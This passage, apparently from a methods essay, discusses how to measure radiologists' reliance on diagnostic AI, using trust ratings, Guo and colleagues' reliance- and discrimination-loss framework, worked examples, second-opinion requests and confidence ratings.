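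Trust ratings may not even track reliance over time. The prostate radiologists rated their trust in the AI at 3 out of 5 after the first experiment and 2.5 after the second. A researcher with only these ratings would have expected agreement with the AI to fall, but it rose from 75.5% of final calls in the first experiment to 78.4% of readings in the second. Both changes are small. Trust would drop by half a point if four of the eight radiologists each lowered their rating by one point. Agreement may have risen because half of the scans in the second experiment were new and easier to read. The AI was also more accurate on the second set.

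Trust questionnaires are still useful despite this objection. If radiologists stop using an AI altogether, low trust may well be why. The objection is to using the scores as evidence that readers know when to follow the AI.

### Relying too little, or on the wrong cases

Readers who need to follow the AI more often have a different problem from readers who follow it in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure how much each problem costs. They define the reliance level as the share of disagreements in which the final decision is the AI's, and then compare four scores:

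- The actual score is what the readers achieved with the AI.
- The baseline is the better of two simple policies, always using the AI's answer or always using the reader's first call.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right.
- The constrained benchmark is the best score the ideal decision-maker could get if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real readers did.

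The loss then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) / (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual score) / (benchmark − baseline)

Suppose that the images in groups A and B contain enough information to tell whether the reader or the AI is right in every disagreement. The table uses the version of group B in which readers defer to the AI.

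| Correct calls out of 200 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 192 | 192 |
| Constrained benchmark | 184 | 184 |
| Actual score | 180 | 120 |
| Baseline | 160 | 160 |
| Reliance loss | 25% | 25% |
| Discrimination loss | 12.5% | 200% |

Both groups follow the AI slightly too rarely, and each loses 8 correct calls as a result. Group B loses another 64 because it follows the AI in the wrong cases, compared with 4 for group A. Getting group B to trust the AI more would therefore address only a small part of its problem.

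Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Participants relied on the AI too much, as the original researchers had suspected, but this only slightly reduced their performance. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept. Guo and colleagues suggest that explanations should help people recognise when the AI is likely to fail, rather than adjust their overall trust in it.

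They also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Participants who made a prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it from the start, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Making a prediction first seems to have brought the amount of reliance closer to the ideal without helping people choose when to rely. The result is also evidence that asking for a first prediction changes the reliance researchers are trying to measure.

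The framework is hardest to apply when every case is different, because nobody knows how well an ideal decision-maker could have done. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit on that performance by assuming that the decision-maker could have foreseen every outcome in the data, and a lower limit by grouping similar cases and finding the best policy for each group. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers. Weight of advice better describes the response of a reader who moves a slider part of the way towards the AI's estimate.

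Together, the eight prostate radiologists could have made at most 488 correct calls out of 600, since either the radiologist or the AI was right in that many readings. An ideal decision-maker who followed the AI in only 37 disagreements, as they did, could have made 416 correct calls, and they made 397. They therefore lost 72 correct calls by following the AI too seldom and 16 by following it in 8 disagreements where it was wrong instead of 8 where it was right. They lost another 3 by abandoning correct answers that the AI shared. The figure of 72 is too high, however, because no radiologist could always have told from the scan who was right.

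A more modest standard uses only the direction of the disagreement:

| Disagreement | Readings | AI right | Radiologist switched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist saw cancer, AI did not | 101 | 82 (81%) | 22 (22%) |
| AI saw cancer, radiologist did not | 80 | 27 (34%) | 15 (19%) |

The AI was far more reliable when it cleared a patient than when it reported a cancer the radiologist had not seen, yet the radiologists switched to its answer about equally often in both cases. In hindsight, they would have made 442 correct calls instead of 397 if they had followed the AI only when it cleared a patient.

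That policy would also have dismissed 19 cancers that radiologists had spotted. It would have avoided 82 false alarms, but that benefit outweighs the missed cancers only if a miss is less than 4.3 times as bad as a false alarm. When only the AI flagged cancer, accepting its answer would have caught 27 cancers and added 53 false alarms, which is worthwhile if a miss is at least twice as bad. A radiologist who thinks a miss is ten times as bad should therefore usually keep her own positive calls and adopt the AI's. By her standard, the radiologists were mostly reasonable to keep 79 of the 101 positive calls, and their serious mistake was rejecting 65 of the AI's 80.

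Relative AI reliance doesn't capture this distinction, because it counts a refused correction as a failure whichever way the AI disagreed with the reader. Guo and colleagues' framework can capture it if researchers choose a scoring rule that penalises misses more heavily than false alarms. They would need to set the penalty before seeing the results, and preferably tell the readers what it is.

### Making the proxies informative

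Second-opinion requests are much more useful when researchers separate them by whether the reader's call was wrong. Group A asked about 15 of its 20 errors (75%) and 5 of its 180 correct calls (3%). Group B asked about 8 of its 80 errors and 12 of its 120 correct calls, which is 10% of each, so its requests were no better targeted than random ones. Researchers have to record the reader's call before the colleague replies, because otherwise a second opinion that corrects an error would make the request look unnecessary.

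It also helps to know what kind of error prompted the request for a second opinion. Half of group A's errors came from accepting a wrong output and half from rejecting a correct one. A colleague's opinion is especially valuable when the reader has accepted a wrong output, because neither the reader nor the AI will flag the error.

Small numbers limit how far researchers can divide the data. Group A's observed rate of 75% is based on only 20 errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 53% to 89%, even if the errors are independent. The veterinary radiologists made only about 13 requests each, too few to break down any one reader's requests further.

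Studies should report confidence ratings separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose the AI is right in 80% of cases. Group A's average confidence is 82% when the AI is right and 72% when it is wrong, while group B's is 80% in both. Both groups average 80% overall, but only group A's readers seem to notice when the AI is wrong.

However, a reader who clearly sees that the AI has mistaken a harmless scar for a tumour should reject the output with high confidence, so a fall in confidence is not always the ideal response to a wrong output. Group A's 72% might be the average of 78% for the 30 wrong outputs it rejected and 54% for the 10 it accepted, which would be close to what a researcher hopes to find. Group B accepted all 40 wrong outputs with 80% confidence.

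If rating every case takes too long, researchers can ask readers at the end how many cases they think they got right. *Knowing About Knowing* subtracts the true number from the estimate to measure how well participants judge themselves. If a group A reader got 180 of 200 cases right but estimated 160, the estimate would be 20 too low. If a group B reader got 120 right and also estimated 160, it would be 40 too high. This method takes only one question, but it can't show which cases a reader misjudged.

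Even after these divisions, the pattern may have nothing to do with the AI. The images the AI gets wrong may be blurred or unusual, so readers would be less confident about them anyway. Having group A read the same cases without the AI can settle this. If their confidence is still 10 points lower on the cases the AI gets wrong, they are responding to difficult images, not to the AI's mistakes.

The initial answers for the two relative measures can also come from a separate reading without AI, so that readers don't have to commit to an answer just before they see the AI's output. Readers may change their answers on a second reading even without AI, so some should read the cases twice without it, and half of the others should use the AI in their first session rather than their second. Eloy and colleagues' experiment had neither safeguard.

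The response screen should also avoid preset answers like those in the veterinary experiment. The slider could have no marker until the reader clicks on it, and the second-opinion box could become two buttons, one of which she has to press. Answering this way for 33 findings per image would be tedious, so researchers could ask about a few findings chosen at random, plus any on which she and the AI disagree. Asking only about disagreements would reveal them to a reader who hadn't yet seen the AI's output.

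Researchers should also provide a real second opinion for each request, and either charge for requests or limit them. They could give each reader, say, 20 second opinions for 200 cases. Readers who would otherwise never ask, or ask about everything, then have a reason to pick the cases where help would be most useful, and researchers can compare their choices directly. But a fixed allowance can't show whether the AI reduces the total number of requests, so charging is better for measuring that.

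These tests need enough cases in which the AI is wrong. An AI that is right in 95% of 200 cases produces only 10 wrong outputs. If a reader's first call is right in seven of those, their relative self-reliance is based on seven decisions, and a single change of mind moves it by 14 percentage points. The prostate experiment had 72 such decisions only because eight radiologists read every scan and the AI was wrong about almost a third of the scans. Researchers testing a very accurate AI can add cases that it gets wrong or alter its output, but readers who notice the frequent errors may become more suspicious than they would be in the clinic.

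### Why keep the proxies

Calculating relative AI reliance requires knowing the true diagnosis for every case. In daily practice, the diagnosis may not be known for years, and may never be known if the radiologist sends the patient home. A hospital can count second-opinion requests immediately, with almost no extra work if its software already records them, and a reader can give a confidence rating in a few seconds.

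The proxies are also suited to tracking change over time. Raees and Papangelis note that most experiments measure reliance in one-off interactions, although it may change as people gain experience with an AI. A department that has logged requests for second opinions for a year before it installs an AI can see whether the requests fall in the first week, drift downwards over six months, or jump after a software update. With 300 cases in each period, a fall from 24 requests to 12 would occur about 4% of the time if nothing had changed. A smaller department would need longer to detect a change of that size.

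Ratings may reveal a problem before readers can describe it. In Schlicker and colleagues' study, participants' confidence fell as an AI for heart sounds deteriorated, though few mentioned the deterioration unprompted. A hospital that saw a similar fall would have good reason to test its AI.

The hospital would still need to find out what caused the change, since new staff, a new policy on second opinions or a run of easier cases could have the same effect. It could take a random sample of cases in which nobody requested a second opinion, from before and after the change, and have a colleague read them without seeing the original report or the AI's output. If the colleague disagrees with more of the later reports, readers may have stopped requesting second opinions in cases that still need them. The hospital would pay for perhaps 200 extra readings instead of checking every case.

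Accuracy can fall even when the rate of requests is steady. If group A gradually came to perform like group B, its accuracy would fall from 90% to 60%, while its request rate, average confidence and agreement with the AI stayed the same. A hospital that relies on these figures should therefore check a sample of cases at regular intervals, even when the figures seem unchanged.
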